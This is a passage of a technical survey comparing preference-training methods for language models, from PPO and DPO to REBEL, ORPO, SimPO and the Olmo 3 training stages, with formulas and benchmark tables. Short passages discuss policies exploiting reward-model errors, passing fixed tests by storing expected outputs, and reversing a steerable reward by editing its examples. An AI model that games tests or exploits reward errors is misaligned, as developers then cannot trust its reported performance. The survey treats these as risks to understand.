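| Method | Size | Any source | Parts of a response | Several objectives | Change after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
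| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GRPO | Yes, within a group | Yes | Not in its basic form | Yes | No |
| DPO | No | Only as pairs | No | Only as one label per pair | No |
| Reward-weighted training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Best-of-n sampling | No | Yes, if available at the time of use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Token-by-token guided decoding | Yes | Only if it can score unfinished text | Yes | Yes | Yes |

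PPO can reward parts of a response because it calculates an advantage for each token. Suppose a solution has three steps with rewards of 1, −1 and 1, where the second step is faulty, and the value model always predicts zero. With λ = 0 the advantages are also 1, −1 and 1, so PPO makes the faulty step less likely. Basic GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the total reward of 1 is above the group's average, GRPO makes all three steps more likely, including the faulty one.

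Reward-weighted training, such as VAR, multiplies the SFT loss by a factor that grows with the reward r as exp(r / β). If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct answer counts 2.7 times as much as a wrong one at β = 1 and 148 times as much at β = 0.2.

Reward-guided decoding doesn't change the policy's weights, so a new reward takes effect at the next response. Best-of-n returns the response with the highest reward and ignores the size of the difference between rewards. Some checkers can't be used during decoding. A program that compares an answer with a known solution works on training questions but not on a new question from a user, though unit tests for code may still be available.

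### Pairs that keep the size of the difference

Some losses keep DPO's pairs and its implicit reward but replace the label with a difference in reward. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use such a loss in an RL stage. In each round the current policy π_t generates a response y to each prompt, and a second response y′ comes from the same policy or from a stored dataset. The loss is

[(1/η) · (log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − log(π(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x))) − (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))]²,

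where η is a step size. The sum Z cancels, as it does in DPO, and the target gap is η times the difference in reward.

REBEL measures the gap from the latest policy rather than from a fixed reference model. A round that fits perfectly multiplies each response's probability by exp(η · r), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Three rounds at η = 1 would therefore take the three-response example to the optimum for β = 1/3, where C has a probability of 0.93. Extra rounds let the policy move further from the starting model unless the reward includes a penalty for doing so.

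Any number can serve as the reward. The experiments used learned reward models, as well as an aesthetic score to train an image generator. The main test was on summaries of Reddit posts, where GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a human.

| Policy | DPO on human pairs | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.7% | 47.2% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
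| 2.8 billion parameters | 53.7% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.2% |

Iterative DPO is the most informative comparison because it uses the same training loop and reward model as REBEL, but reduces each difference in reward to a label for which response scored higher. REBEL's lead of 7 to 8 points therefore estimates how much using the size of the difference helped, although REBEL also moved the model slightly further from its starting point. A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained with REBEL scored 78.1%, about level with published results for PPO and RLOO, which also use reward sizes.

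The benefit was smaller on general chat. Gao, Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and with one round of REBEL, using the same pairs, each made up of the best and worst of five responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, REBEL scored 48.3% and DPO 44.9% after correction for length, but 41.8% and 41.6% without it. On Arena-Hard, REBEL scored 34.5 and DPO 34.0. The best and worst of five responses usually differ clearly, so a label that records only which is better may lose little information. Two more rounds of REBEL lowered its Arena-Hard score to 30.0, which the team attributed to overfitting.

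Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) can use the size of the reward gap between two responses, with stored pairs and no RL stage. NVIDIA introduced it in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) and used three rounds of it to produce Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. A reward model had ranked most of the preference data, so the reward gaps were already available.

Let a be the gap in implicit reward between two responses, and let b be the gap in explicit reward, multiplied by a scale that the developer sets. RPO minimises a distance between a and b. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, study two distances, the squared distance (a − b)² / 2 and the KL divergence between the preference probabilities that the two gaps imply:

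σ(b) · log(σ(b) / σ(a)) + (1 − σ(b)) · log((1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a))).

If b is 2, the explicit reward implies an 88% preference, and the loss is lowest when the policy implies the same preference. If b is infinite, the formula reduces to −log σ(a), which is the DPO loss. IPO uses the squared distance with the same b for every pair. With several responses per prompt, the KL version becomes BRAIn's loss. The squared version, also with several responses per prompt, has the same gradient as RLOO when it is used on fresh samples.

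To compare these options, Sun and colleagues treated the scores of a 340-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth. They used it to label or score the training responses and to measure how often each trained model beat its starting model. The table shows these win rates on AlpacaEval prompts.

| Method | Responses | Reward | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Stored | Judge's labels | 71.6% | 82.2% |
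| RPO, KL distance | Stored | Judge's scores | 72.8% | 80.9% |
| RPO, squared distance | Stored | Judge's scores | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| RPO, KL distance | New | Judge's scores | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| RPO, KL distance | New | Reward model trained on the judge's labels | 58.5% | 52.2% |

On stored pairs, using the size of each reward difference did not consistently improve on DPO, and the results were much worse with a squared-distance loss. REBEL also uses a squared loss, but it trains on newly generated responses. Reward sizes seem to help only when both the loss and the data are suitable.

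DDO-RM (2026) builds a target for a whole set of candidate responses. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, first turn the policy's average log-probability per token for each candidate into a share pᵢ, so that the shares add up to one. The target share is

qᵢ ∝ pᵢ · exp(rᵢ / β),

and the loss is −Σᵢ qᵢ · log pᵢ. With two candidates at equal shares, rewards of 2 and 0 and β = 1, the target shares are 0.88 and 0.12, as in BRAIn. But once the policy reaches those shares, the next target is 0.98 and 0.02, because the formula starts from the current policy. Repeated training on the same candidates therefore moves towards certainty, and no fixed reference model holds it back.

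A 410-million-parameter model trained with DDO-RM ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO and 50% for guessing. The test may favor DDO-RM because it ranks responses by the policy's own score, which DDO-RM trains directly, while DPO trains a ratio to the reference model. Zhang and colleagues call the result preliminary and say that PPO with the same reward model would be a fairer comparison. They also warn that DDO-RM is more sensitive to badly calibrated rewards than methods that use only the order of responses. REBEL also depends on the size of rewards, so doubling every reward doubles its target gaps but leaves DPO's labels unchanged.

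### Turning a checkable answer into pairs

DPO can learn from an automatic checker if the developer first converts the checker's results into preference pairs. The model generates several answers to each question, and the checker marks each one correct or incorrect. The developer then pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, labels the correct one as preferred, and runs DPO as usual.

The conversion needs at least one correct answer and one incorrect answer. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts have only a 34% chance of including a correct answer. GRPO has the same problem, because the advantages are all zero when every answer in a group gets the same reward.

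DPO does lose information about how hard a question was if it uses only one pair per question. If one of eight answers is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. If seven are correct, each gets 0.38 and the single wrong answer gets −2.65, so a rare success counts for much more than a routine one. A single DPO pair starts with the same weight in both cases. Using all seven possible pairs restores the pattern, at least on the first step. When only one answer is correct, for example, it appears in every pair and receives seven times the push of each wrong answer.

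Partial credit is harder to recover from a preference label, which records only which of two programs did better. If one program passes ten tests, the label is the same whether the other passes nine or none. If the better program passes only two tests, DPO still trains the model to prefer it, and the label doesn't show that both programs failed.

The labels are also always consistent, because a correct answer is always preferred to a wrong one. DPO then has no finite target for the gap, which is the weakness IPO addresses. With rewards of 1 and 0, REBEL has a target gap of η.

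These losses may not matter much in practice. When Lanchantin and colleagues gave online DPO and GRPO the same answer checker, the two methods did about equally well on maths.

### Several objectives with one set of pairs

Any method that accepts a numerical reward can combine objectives by adding up weighted scores. DPO doesn't take a numerical reward, so it can't combine them this way. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends DPO to several objectives with multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which uses preference pairs for one objective and reward models for the others.

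Take two objectives, helpfulness and safety, with weights w_h and w_s. At the optimum, β times the log-ratio gap h equals the combined difference in reward, w_h · Δr_h + w_s · Δr_s, where each Δ is the winner's reward minus the loser's. Solving for the helpfulness difference and putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for a helpfulness pair:

−log σ((β · h − w_s · Δr_s) / w_h).

Suppose β = 1, both weights are 0.5, and the safety model scores the more helpful response 2 points lower than the other. The loss at the start of training is 0.13, so the pair has little influence. If the safety model instead scores the more helpful response 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13 and the pair has a strong influence. In the first case, where helpfulness and safety conflict, if people prefer the more helpful response for its helpfulness 73% of the time, the loss is lowest at h = −0.5. The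 policy should then favour the less helpful response, because the other response's weighted advantage in helpfulness is only half a point, while its weighted disadvantage in safety is a full point.

MODPO's loss can take a reward from any source. If the preference labels are assigned by coin flip, the true preference gap is zero, and training makes the implicit reward match the weighted explicit rewards. MODPO then becomes another way to train on differences in reward.

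On safety data, training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with multi-objective RLHF. Zhou and colleagues trained models at six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness and found, using automatic evaluators, that MODPO's trade-offs between the two were at least as good as RLHF's. MODPO did better on helpfulness and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a policy can easily learn to be harmless by refusing.

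Each weighting still needs its own training run, so MODPO passes the fourth test but not the fifth. Weighted sums also cannot express some preferences. If three responses score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.4, 1.4) on the two objectives, no pair of weights ranks the balanced response first.

### Inferring what a user wants

MODPO requires someone to name the objectives and choose the weights, whereas variational preference learning (VPL) infers a user's preferences from a few of their choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives each user a hidden variable z, a list of numbers representing what distinguishes that user's preferences. An encoder takes several of the user's labelled comparisons and outputs a Gaussian distribution over z. The reward model scores response y to prompt x as r(x, y, z).

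Training maximises

E[log σ(r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z))] − KL(q(z | the user's comparisons) ‖ p(z)),

where the expectation is over z drawn from the encoder's distribution q, and p is a standard Gaussian prior. This is an evidence lower bound like AVA's, with z in place of the reward.

A developer can also train the policy with z as an extra input, sampling many values of z during training. When a new user labels a few pairs, the encoder infers z from them and the policy adapts without further training. This method passes the fifth test for the kinds of users covered in training. Poddar and colleagues demonstrated this adaptation with policies for simulated robots and navigation tasks. Their language model experiments measured only the accuracy of the reward.

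VPL's accuracies looked good in tests with artificial users, which were built from GPT-4's ratings of responses. Each type of user cared about one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) later tested VPL on the same kind of data with newer models.

| Study | Model | User types | Single reward | VPL |
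| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | 2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | 4 | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Kim and Kim | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Kim and Kim | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 57.4% | 57.1% |

With four types of user, the encoder in the later study gave every user the same distribution at every penalty strength tested, a failure called posterior collapse. The reward model could predict most choices from the text alone, so z added little during training and VPL became an ordinary single-reward model. With two types, z varied between users at the setting in the table, but accuracy did not improve. The single-reward baselines differ considerably between the two studies, so their data or training must differ too, and the later result does not prove the earlier one wrong.

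As a remedy, Kim and Kim reverse all of a user's choices to create an imaginary opposite user, and train the encoder to give the two users opposite average values of z. With four user types, this raised accuracy to 62.2%. Neither study used real people with known differences. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) adapts VPL to general preference data, but sets the variance of z to zero during evaluation, so its predictions don't account for uncertainty about the user.

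### Changing the reward with examples

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM). This method puts example comparisons in the reward model's prompt, before the response to be scored, and has no separate encoder. Different examples produce different rewards from the same weights.

The model outputs two numbers for each response, a utility u and a confidence s. For a pair, the difference in utility gives a preference probability μ = σ(u_w − u_l). The confidences add up to a concentration κ, after a transformation that keeps it above 1. Together they define a Beta distribution over z, which here means the probability that the first response wins under the standard that the examples illustrate:

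z ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ).

Its mean is μ, and a larger κ makes it narrower. With μ = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.16 at κ = 5 and 0.06 at κ = 50.

The training loss for a pair is

−E[log z] + λ_N · KL(Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ) ‖ Beta(1, 1)),

where Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution and λ_N is a regularisation weight. The first term pushes z towards 1, and the second pulls the distribution back towards uniform. At λ_N = 1 the loss is lowest at Beta(2, 1), which has a mean of 2/3. This is the ordinary Bayesian answer for somebody who starts with no opinion and sees one win.

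In the experiments, λ_N was much smaller, at 0.1 divided by the number of examples N. With eight examples, the minimum is Beta(81, 1), which has a mean of 0.988. This weight has the same effect as counting the single label 80 times. The concentration therefore grows with N partly because the developer's schedule lowers λ_N, and not only because the examples are informative.

Hong and colleagues tested accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs on chat, safety, code and maths.

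| Reward model | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICRM | 1 | 60.5% |
| ICRM | 8 | 67.6% |
| ICRM | 64 | 70.8% |
| Bradley–Terry | None | 70.2% |
| Bradley–Terry | 64 | 67.8% |

ICRM needs 64 examples to match a conventional reward model that needs none. Its advantage is that it can follow a different standard. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, it followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of pairs. When only some examples were reversed, the share of its choices that changed roughly matched the share of examples reversed. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two shares was 0.10 for the full method, 0.25 without the penalty and 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry model trained with examples in its prompt.

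ICRM can also replace a checker. Given eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples, it supplied the reward for GRPO training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The trained model scored 53.8% on MATH500, compared with 50.4% when the reward came from an exact-match checker and 51.4% when it came from a Bradley–Terry model. On 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so ICRM's lead could be due to chance.

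Changing the examples changes the reward but not a policy already trained on the old one. Suppose RLHF has trained a policy on rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C at β = 1, and new examples reverse these rewards. The policy still answers C 53% of the time. The developer can retrain it, or generate several responses and pick the one with the highest new reward. Eight samples include at least one A about 80% of the time. Picking among samples works less well if the policy was optimised more strongly for the old reward. With β = 0.25 in the original training, A's probability is about 0.0008, and eight samples include it less than 1% of the time.

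### Does a flexible reward give the policy more to exploit?

A method that uses more of the reward is also more exposed to its errors, and a comparison by Sun and colleagues supports this. When they trained online against a reward model fitted to the judge's labels, the learned reward kept rising while the judge's score fell. DPO, which used only the labels, did far better. With the larger model, its win rate was 82.2%, compared with 52.2% for online training. Swamy and colleagues, however, had found that online training did better than offline training. Which method does better can therefore depend on the quality of the learned reward.

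Using the size of rewards adds a risk, because a reward model can rank two responses correctly but misjudge the gap between them. Suppose it scores the better response 6 points above the other when the true gap is 0.5. The preference label is still correct, so DPO's first step gives that pair the same weight as any other, while REBEL's first step is 12 times as large as it should be. With repeated training on the pair, however, DPO can keep widening the gap in log-probability between the two responses, while REBEL's target for a round is an increase of 6η.

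Hong and colleagues' theorem about the minimum keeps each preference probability below 1, and they describe it as a guarantee against overoptimisation of the reward model. But the theorem treats the mean and concentration of each pair as free numbers, and a moderate probability can still favour the wrong response. A policy could exploit that error. Steering by example also creates a new point of attack, because anyone who can edit the examples can reverse the reward. The team recommends restricting who may edit them.

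The objection is weakest for the second test. A developer who can use any source of reward can choose a more reliable one, as DeepSeek did when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-based checks. A checker still rewards only what it checks, so a correct final answer gets full reward even if the reasoning is wrong, and a program can pass a fixed set of tests by storing the expected outputs.

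## How many training stages a method needs

Using a learned reward instead of an automatic checker adds a training stage, because a developer has to train the reward model first. Researchers count stages differently depending on whether they include SFT. Liu and colleagues call RLHF two-stage and DPO one-stage, because only RLHF trains a separate reward model. They also describe the whole RLHF pipeline, including SFT, as having three stages, as do Raheja and Pochhi. With SFT included, DPO can also be called two-stage.

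### Counting the stages

The table applies both meanings to four methods. One of them, odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), combines SFT and preference training in a single loss.

| Method | Reward model, then policy | SFT, then preference training | All training runs | Source of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-based RLHF | 2 | 2 | 3 | People |
| DPO on human labels | 1 | 2 | 2 | People |
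| DPO on reward-labelled samples | 2 | 2 | 3 | A reward model, itself trained on comparisons |
| ORPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | People or another model |

The fourth column is the most useful to a developer because each training run needs its own data, settings and checks before the next can start. DPO needs one fewer run than PPO only if the labels already exist. DPO-sft, which uses a reward model to label the SFT model's samples, needs as many runs as PPO. AVA needs the extra run if its reward head is used to train a separate policy with PPO, but not if its objective trains the policy directly.

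These counts leave out the work of producing labels. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five responses to each prompt from an instruction-tuned model, scored them with a reward model that somebody else had trained, and kept the best and worst as a pair. They trained only one model themselves, but their method depended on the reward model, and a stronger one gave much better results.

Repeated rounds make counting harder still. NVIDIA's three rounds of reward-aware preference optimisation could count as one stage or three.

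### Why preference training usually follows SFT

Both responses in a preference pair are normally attempts to answer the prompt. The label marks the better one, but nothing in the pair shows that answering is better than continuing the text, which is what a pretrained model often does. SFT teaches the model to answer, and preference training then changes which answers it is likely to give.

Another reason to run SFT first is that the optimal policy depends on the reference model's probabilities. Suppose a pretrained model answers a question 1% of the time and otherwise writes unrelated text, and an answer earns 2 points more reward than unrelated text. At β = 1, the optimal policy answers 7% of the time. If SFT first raises the share of answers to 90%, the optimal policy answers 98.5% of the time.

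In Du and colleagues' experiments, skipping SFT before DPO lowered the average reward for both Llama models but raised it for Qwen2.5 7B.

Reinforcement learning can also start from a pretrained model, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, including one trained this way, called RL-Zero. The researchers had deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on selected text, so the pretrained model had already learned some of what SFT usually teaches. It did much better with plain prompts than with a chat template, whose special formatting was mostly absent from its training text.

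### ORPO: one loss for both jobs

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) used SFT to train OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on only the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset. The rejected responses became more likely too, sometimes more likely than the preferred ones. Both kinds of response share the general style of a dialogue, and the SFT loss has no term for the rejected response. In a two-stage pipeline, preference training then has to reverse part of this effect.

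ORPO adds the missing term to the SFT loss. Let P(y | x) be the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens, and define its odds as P / (1 − P). The loss for a pair is

−log P(y_w | x) − λ · log σ(log(odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x))).

The first term is ordinary SFT on the winner. The second term, weighted by λ, is small when the winner's odds are much higher than the loser's. Neither term uses a reference model.

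If P is 0.5 for the winner and 0.4 for the loser, their odds are 1 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The SFT term is 0.69 and the preference term is 0.51 before weighting, so the total is 0.74 at λ = 0.1.

Averaging over tokens is essential here because the odds ratio would otherwise be almost the same as the ordinary probability ratio. A 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability P of about 10^−30, so its odds, P/(1 − P), are almost equal to P.

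A gradient step on the preference term changes the weights in the direction

λ · δ · [∇ log P(y_w | x) / (1 − P(y_w | x)) − ∇ log P(y_l | x) / (1 − P(y_l | x))],

where δ = 1 / (1 + odds ratio). The factor δ is close to 1 when the model strongly favours the loser and close to 0 when it strongly favours the winner. The table shows the resulting weights before multiplying by λ.

| P of winner | P of loser | Odds ratio | δ | Upward weight on winner | Downward weight on loser |
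| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.50 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

The SFT term always raises the winner with a weight of 1. At λ = 0.1, the preference term adds at most 0.12 in any of these rows, so ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild correction. (Hong, Lee and Thorne write that the denominators amplify the gradient when P is low, but 1 / (1 − P) grows as P rises.)

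The loss uses odds instead of plain probabilities because the loser's probability then doesn't have to fall as far to reach the same loss. In the last row, the winner is at 0.6 and the loser at 0.3, which gives an odds ratio of 3.5. For a plain probability ratio of 3.5, the loser would have to fall to 0.17. In training with the probability ratio, the losing responses quickly became very unlikely, whereas with the odds ratio this happened only after overfitting began.

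The weight λ on the preference term also matters. With Mistral 7B at λ = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely, but the rejected ones did not become less likely. At λ = 0.5, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At λ = 1, both became less likely, so an SFT term does not prevent likelihood displacement if the preference term is too strong. The model trained at λ = 1 was also worse at maths, reasoning and extracting information than the model trained at λ = 0.1, though better at role-play and open-ended questions.

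### What the ORPO results showed

In the headline results from 2024, ORPO did as well as or better than SFT followed by DPO. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, won 71.8% of comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval after ORPO, 50.6% after SFT and DPO, and 48.4% after SFT alone. Mistral 7B scored 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2 after ORPO, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr-β, which is the same pretrained model after SFT and DPO. Both scores have a standard error of about one point, so the result is a tie, but ORPO did not use Zephyr's separate SFT dataset.

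The Phi-2 comparison gave ORPO an advantage because ORPO trained for up to ten epochs, while SFT trained for one and DPO for up to three. Hong, Lee and Thorne point out that ORPO needs only two forward passes per pair where DPO needs four, because it has no reference model. But ten epochs of ORPO take 20 forward passes per pair, while one epoch of SFT and three of DPO take 13 in total, so the single-stage method could use more computation than the two-stage one. In the same experiments, Llama-2 7B trained with SFT and DPO gave answers that could not be scored, which suggests that the baseline training had failed.

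Meng and colleagues later compared the methods with their own, simple preference optimisation (SimPO), starting from the same SFT checkpoints and tuning each method. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Before | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 8.4% | 14.7% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1% | 24.5% | 26.8% | 32.1% |
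| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 6.2% | 12.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0% | 28.5% | 40.3% | 44.7% |

ORPO came last of the three in every row. It can be trained without a separate SFT stage, but Meng and colleagues started it from the same SFT checkpoints as the other methods to make the comparison fair. They report that this gave better results than starting from pretrained models.

### SimPO: fewer models, same number of stages

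Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to fix a mismatch in DPO. DPO rewards a response for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, but the trained policy generates text using only its own probabilities. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

SimPO therefore uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward. Its loss is

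−log σ(β · log P(y_w | x) − β · log P(y_l | x) − γ),

where P is the same geometric mean as in ORPO and γ is a target margin. With β = 2, γ = 1 and the earlier values of 0.5 and 0.4, the winner leads by 0.45 but the loss is still 1.01, higher than the 0.69 it would be if the lead equalled the margin. To reach the margin, the winner's typical token has to be 1.65 times as likely as the loser's.

Dropping the reference model cut running time by about 20% and memory per GPU by about 10%, compared with an ordinary implementation of DPO. A developer can get the same memory saving in DPO by computing the reference probabilities beforehand.

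SimPO still needs SFT. In the experiments that began with pretrained models, Meng and colleagues first fine-tuned on a dataset of 200,000 conversations and then ran SimPO on preference pairs. PPO can hold four models in memory, DPO usually holds two and SimPO holds one, and all three normally follow a separate SFT stage. Holding fewer models can reduce the hardware a run needs, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs.

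SimPO also has no KL penalty, but in practice the trained policy stayed fairly close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues attribute this partly to a small learning rate and varied data. They acknowledge that without a penalty the model could reach a low loss and still degenerate.

### One run or two?

The main argument for joint training is that a second stage can erase what the model learned in the first. For example, a model might have a single weight w, an SFT loss of w² and a preference loss of (w − 1)². Minimising the SFT loss and then the preference loss ends at w = 1, where the SFT loss is 1. Minimising their sum instead ends at w = 0.5, where each loss is 0.25. Real preference training uses small steps and stops early, so it usually erases only part of what the model learned from SFT.

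*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared reward models trained from checkpoints saved after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in one open recipe. Starting from the SFT checkpoint improved reasoning results by about 8.5% over starting from the pretrained model, but most of that gain disappeared when training started from the later checkpoints. These results measure how useful each checkpoint is as a basis for a reward model, which may differ from how well the checkpoint itself answers questions.

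Separate stages let a developer choose different settings for each. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, reran the stages of the Olmo 3 recipe. Its SFT run made two passes through the data at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, while its DPO run made a single pass at 1 × 10⁻⁶, a rate 80 times smaller. A developer who combines the two stages has to choose one learning rate that suits both.

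SFT and preference training also use different data. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 had about 2.3 million SFT examples but only 200,000 preference pairs. To use ORPO on all the SFT examples, a developer would need a rejected response for each one. More pairs would not always help. Ettinger and colleagues found that scores on AlpacaEval and on logic puzzles stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition maths had not yet levelled off.

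Another experiment separated the two kinds of update in a joint loss. It started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, and used preferred responses from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model.

| Training | Average over ten benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 |
| More SFT on the preferred responses | 64.5 |
| DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones | 72.9 |

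Imitating the preferred responses made the model worse, but learning to prefer them to responses from Qwen3 0.6B made it better. ORPO gives most of its weight to imitation, so its two terms would probably work against each other on these data. But the experiment did not test a joint loss, and the result may depend on the earlier SFT. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned from better examples. A pretrained model might have gained from imitating the same responses.

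Separate stages also let a developer test a model before continuing, but the best model after one stage may not be the best starting point for the next. When Ettinger and colleagues limited how much longer preferred responses could be than rejected ones, the model gave shorter answers and scored lower on maths after DPO than the model trained without the limit, but it did better after reinforcement learning. They suggest that shorter answers made better use of the fixed length allowed in that stage.

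### The stages of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version released in late 2025, went through three stages after pretraining.

| Stage | Amount of data | Source of the training signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 2.3 million examples | Mostly responses from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | Qwen3 32B's response always counts as better than Qwen3 0.6B's |
| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | Automatic checks for maths, code and precise instructions, and a language model as judge for chat |

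The DPO stage needed no human comparisons or reward model, because each response was labeled by which model wrote it. The hidden stage was generating text with two existing models.

Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, had an extra training stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. On an intermediate 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8. The recipe is written as "SFT, DPO, RL", but the Instruct model went through four runs, counting the Think model's SFT.

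The results of the Instruct model's DPO stage depended heavily on how the team made the preference pairs. DPO raised the SFT checkpoint's average score from 51.9 to 55.4 with pairs chosen by an updated GPT judge, to 57.4 when the team made sure the rejected responses were poor, and to 60.4 when they added pairs from the two Qwen models. The updated judge on its own was no better than the older preference data, probably because all the responses it compared were good.

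The next table shows the 32-billion-parameter models at each training stage. "Longer RL" is Olmo 3.1 Think, for which the team extended reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Benchmark | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
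| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Most scores rose, but a later stage undid some of an earlier stage's gains in chat. DPO raised the Think model's AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, then reinforcement learning erased nearly half of that gain and longer training erased the rest. The Instruct model lost about a third of its gain. In a smaller experiment, training only with rewards for following precise instructions lowered chat scores, while a mixture that included a judge's rewards for chat kept them high. The mixture works on the same principle as joint training, because it keeps the earlier goal in the later objective.

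Scores after successive stages do not show what would happen without one of them. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Think model.

| Stages | Average over ten benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then RL | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RL | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points to the average score when no reinforcement learning followed and 2.2 points when it did, so the model mostly learned different things from the two stages. The team's measurements imply an evaluation error of about 0.2 points for such an average, but that doesn't include variation between training runs, and these results come from single runs.

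On competition maths, DPO raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts was correct, so it did more than make the model choose its best existing answers more often. *DeepSeekMath* had found no such improvement from reinforcement learning with GRPO. The difference is plausible because the DPO pairs came from other models, whereas GRPO learns only from answers generated by the model being trained.

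Olmo 3 kept reinforcement learning and ran DPO before it. DPO did the job that a reward model and PPO had done in InstructGPT, so reinforcement learning could be used mainly for tasks with checkable answers, along with some chat. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order for the previous generation. The smaller OLMo 2 models used PPO and needed a reward model, probably as a starting point for the value model, even though automatic checks supplied the rewards. Switching to GRPO for the 32-billion-parameter version removed the need for a reward model, which saved a training run without changing the named stages.

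The number of stages is a poor guide to how much compute they use. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the team tried four SFT learning rates in parallel, each using 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 GPU-hours. Continuing reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 added no new stage but took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. A DPO sweep took only about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each run.

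Researchers were still using the recipe in 2026, and its separate checkpoints let them change one part at a time. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used the SFT and DPO stages but left out the final reinforcement learning stage. *WildTrace* started its DPO run from the released SFT checkpoint and its GRPO run from the released DPO checkpoint.

Closed laboratories disclose too little about how they train their current models for outsiders to count the stages. Releasing a model's weights does not reveal the number of stages either. Meng and colleagues treated the Instruct versions of Llama 3 and Mistral as SFT models, but could not tell whether the developers had stopped at SFT or gone on to full RLHF.

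## Methods that leave the starting model unchanged

Preference training changes a language model's weights, but a developer can instead keep them fixed and apply a reward while the model generates its response. This approach is often called inference-time or test-time alignment.

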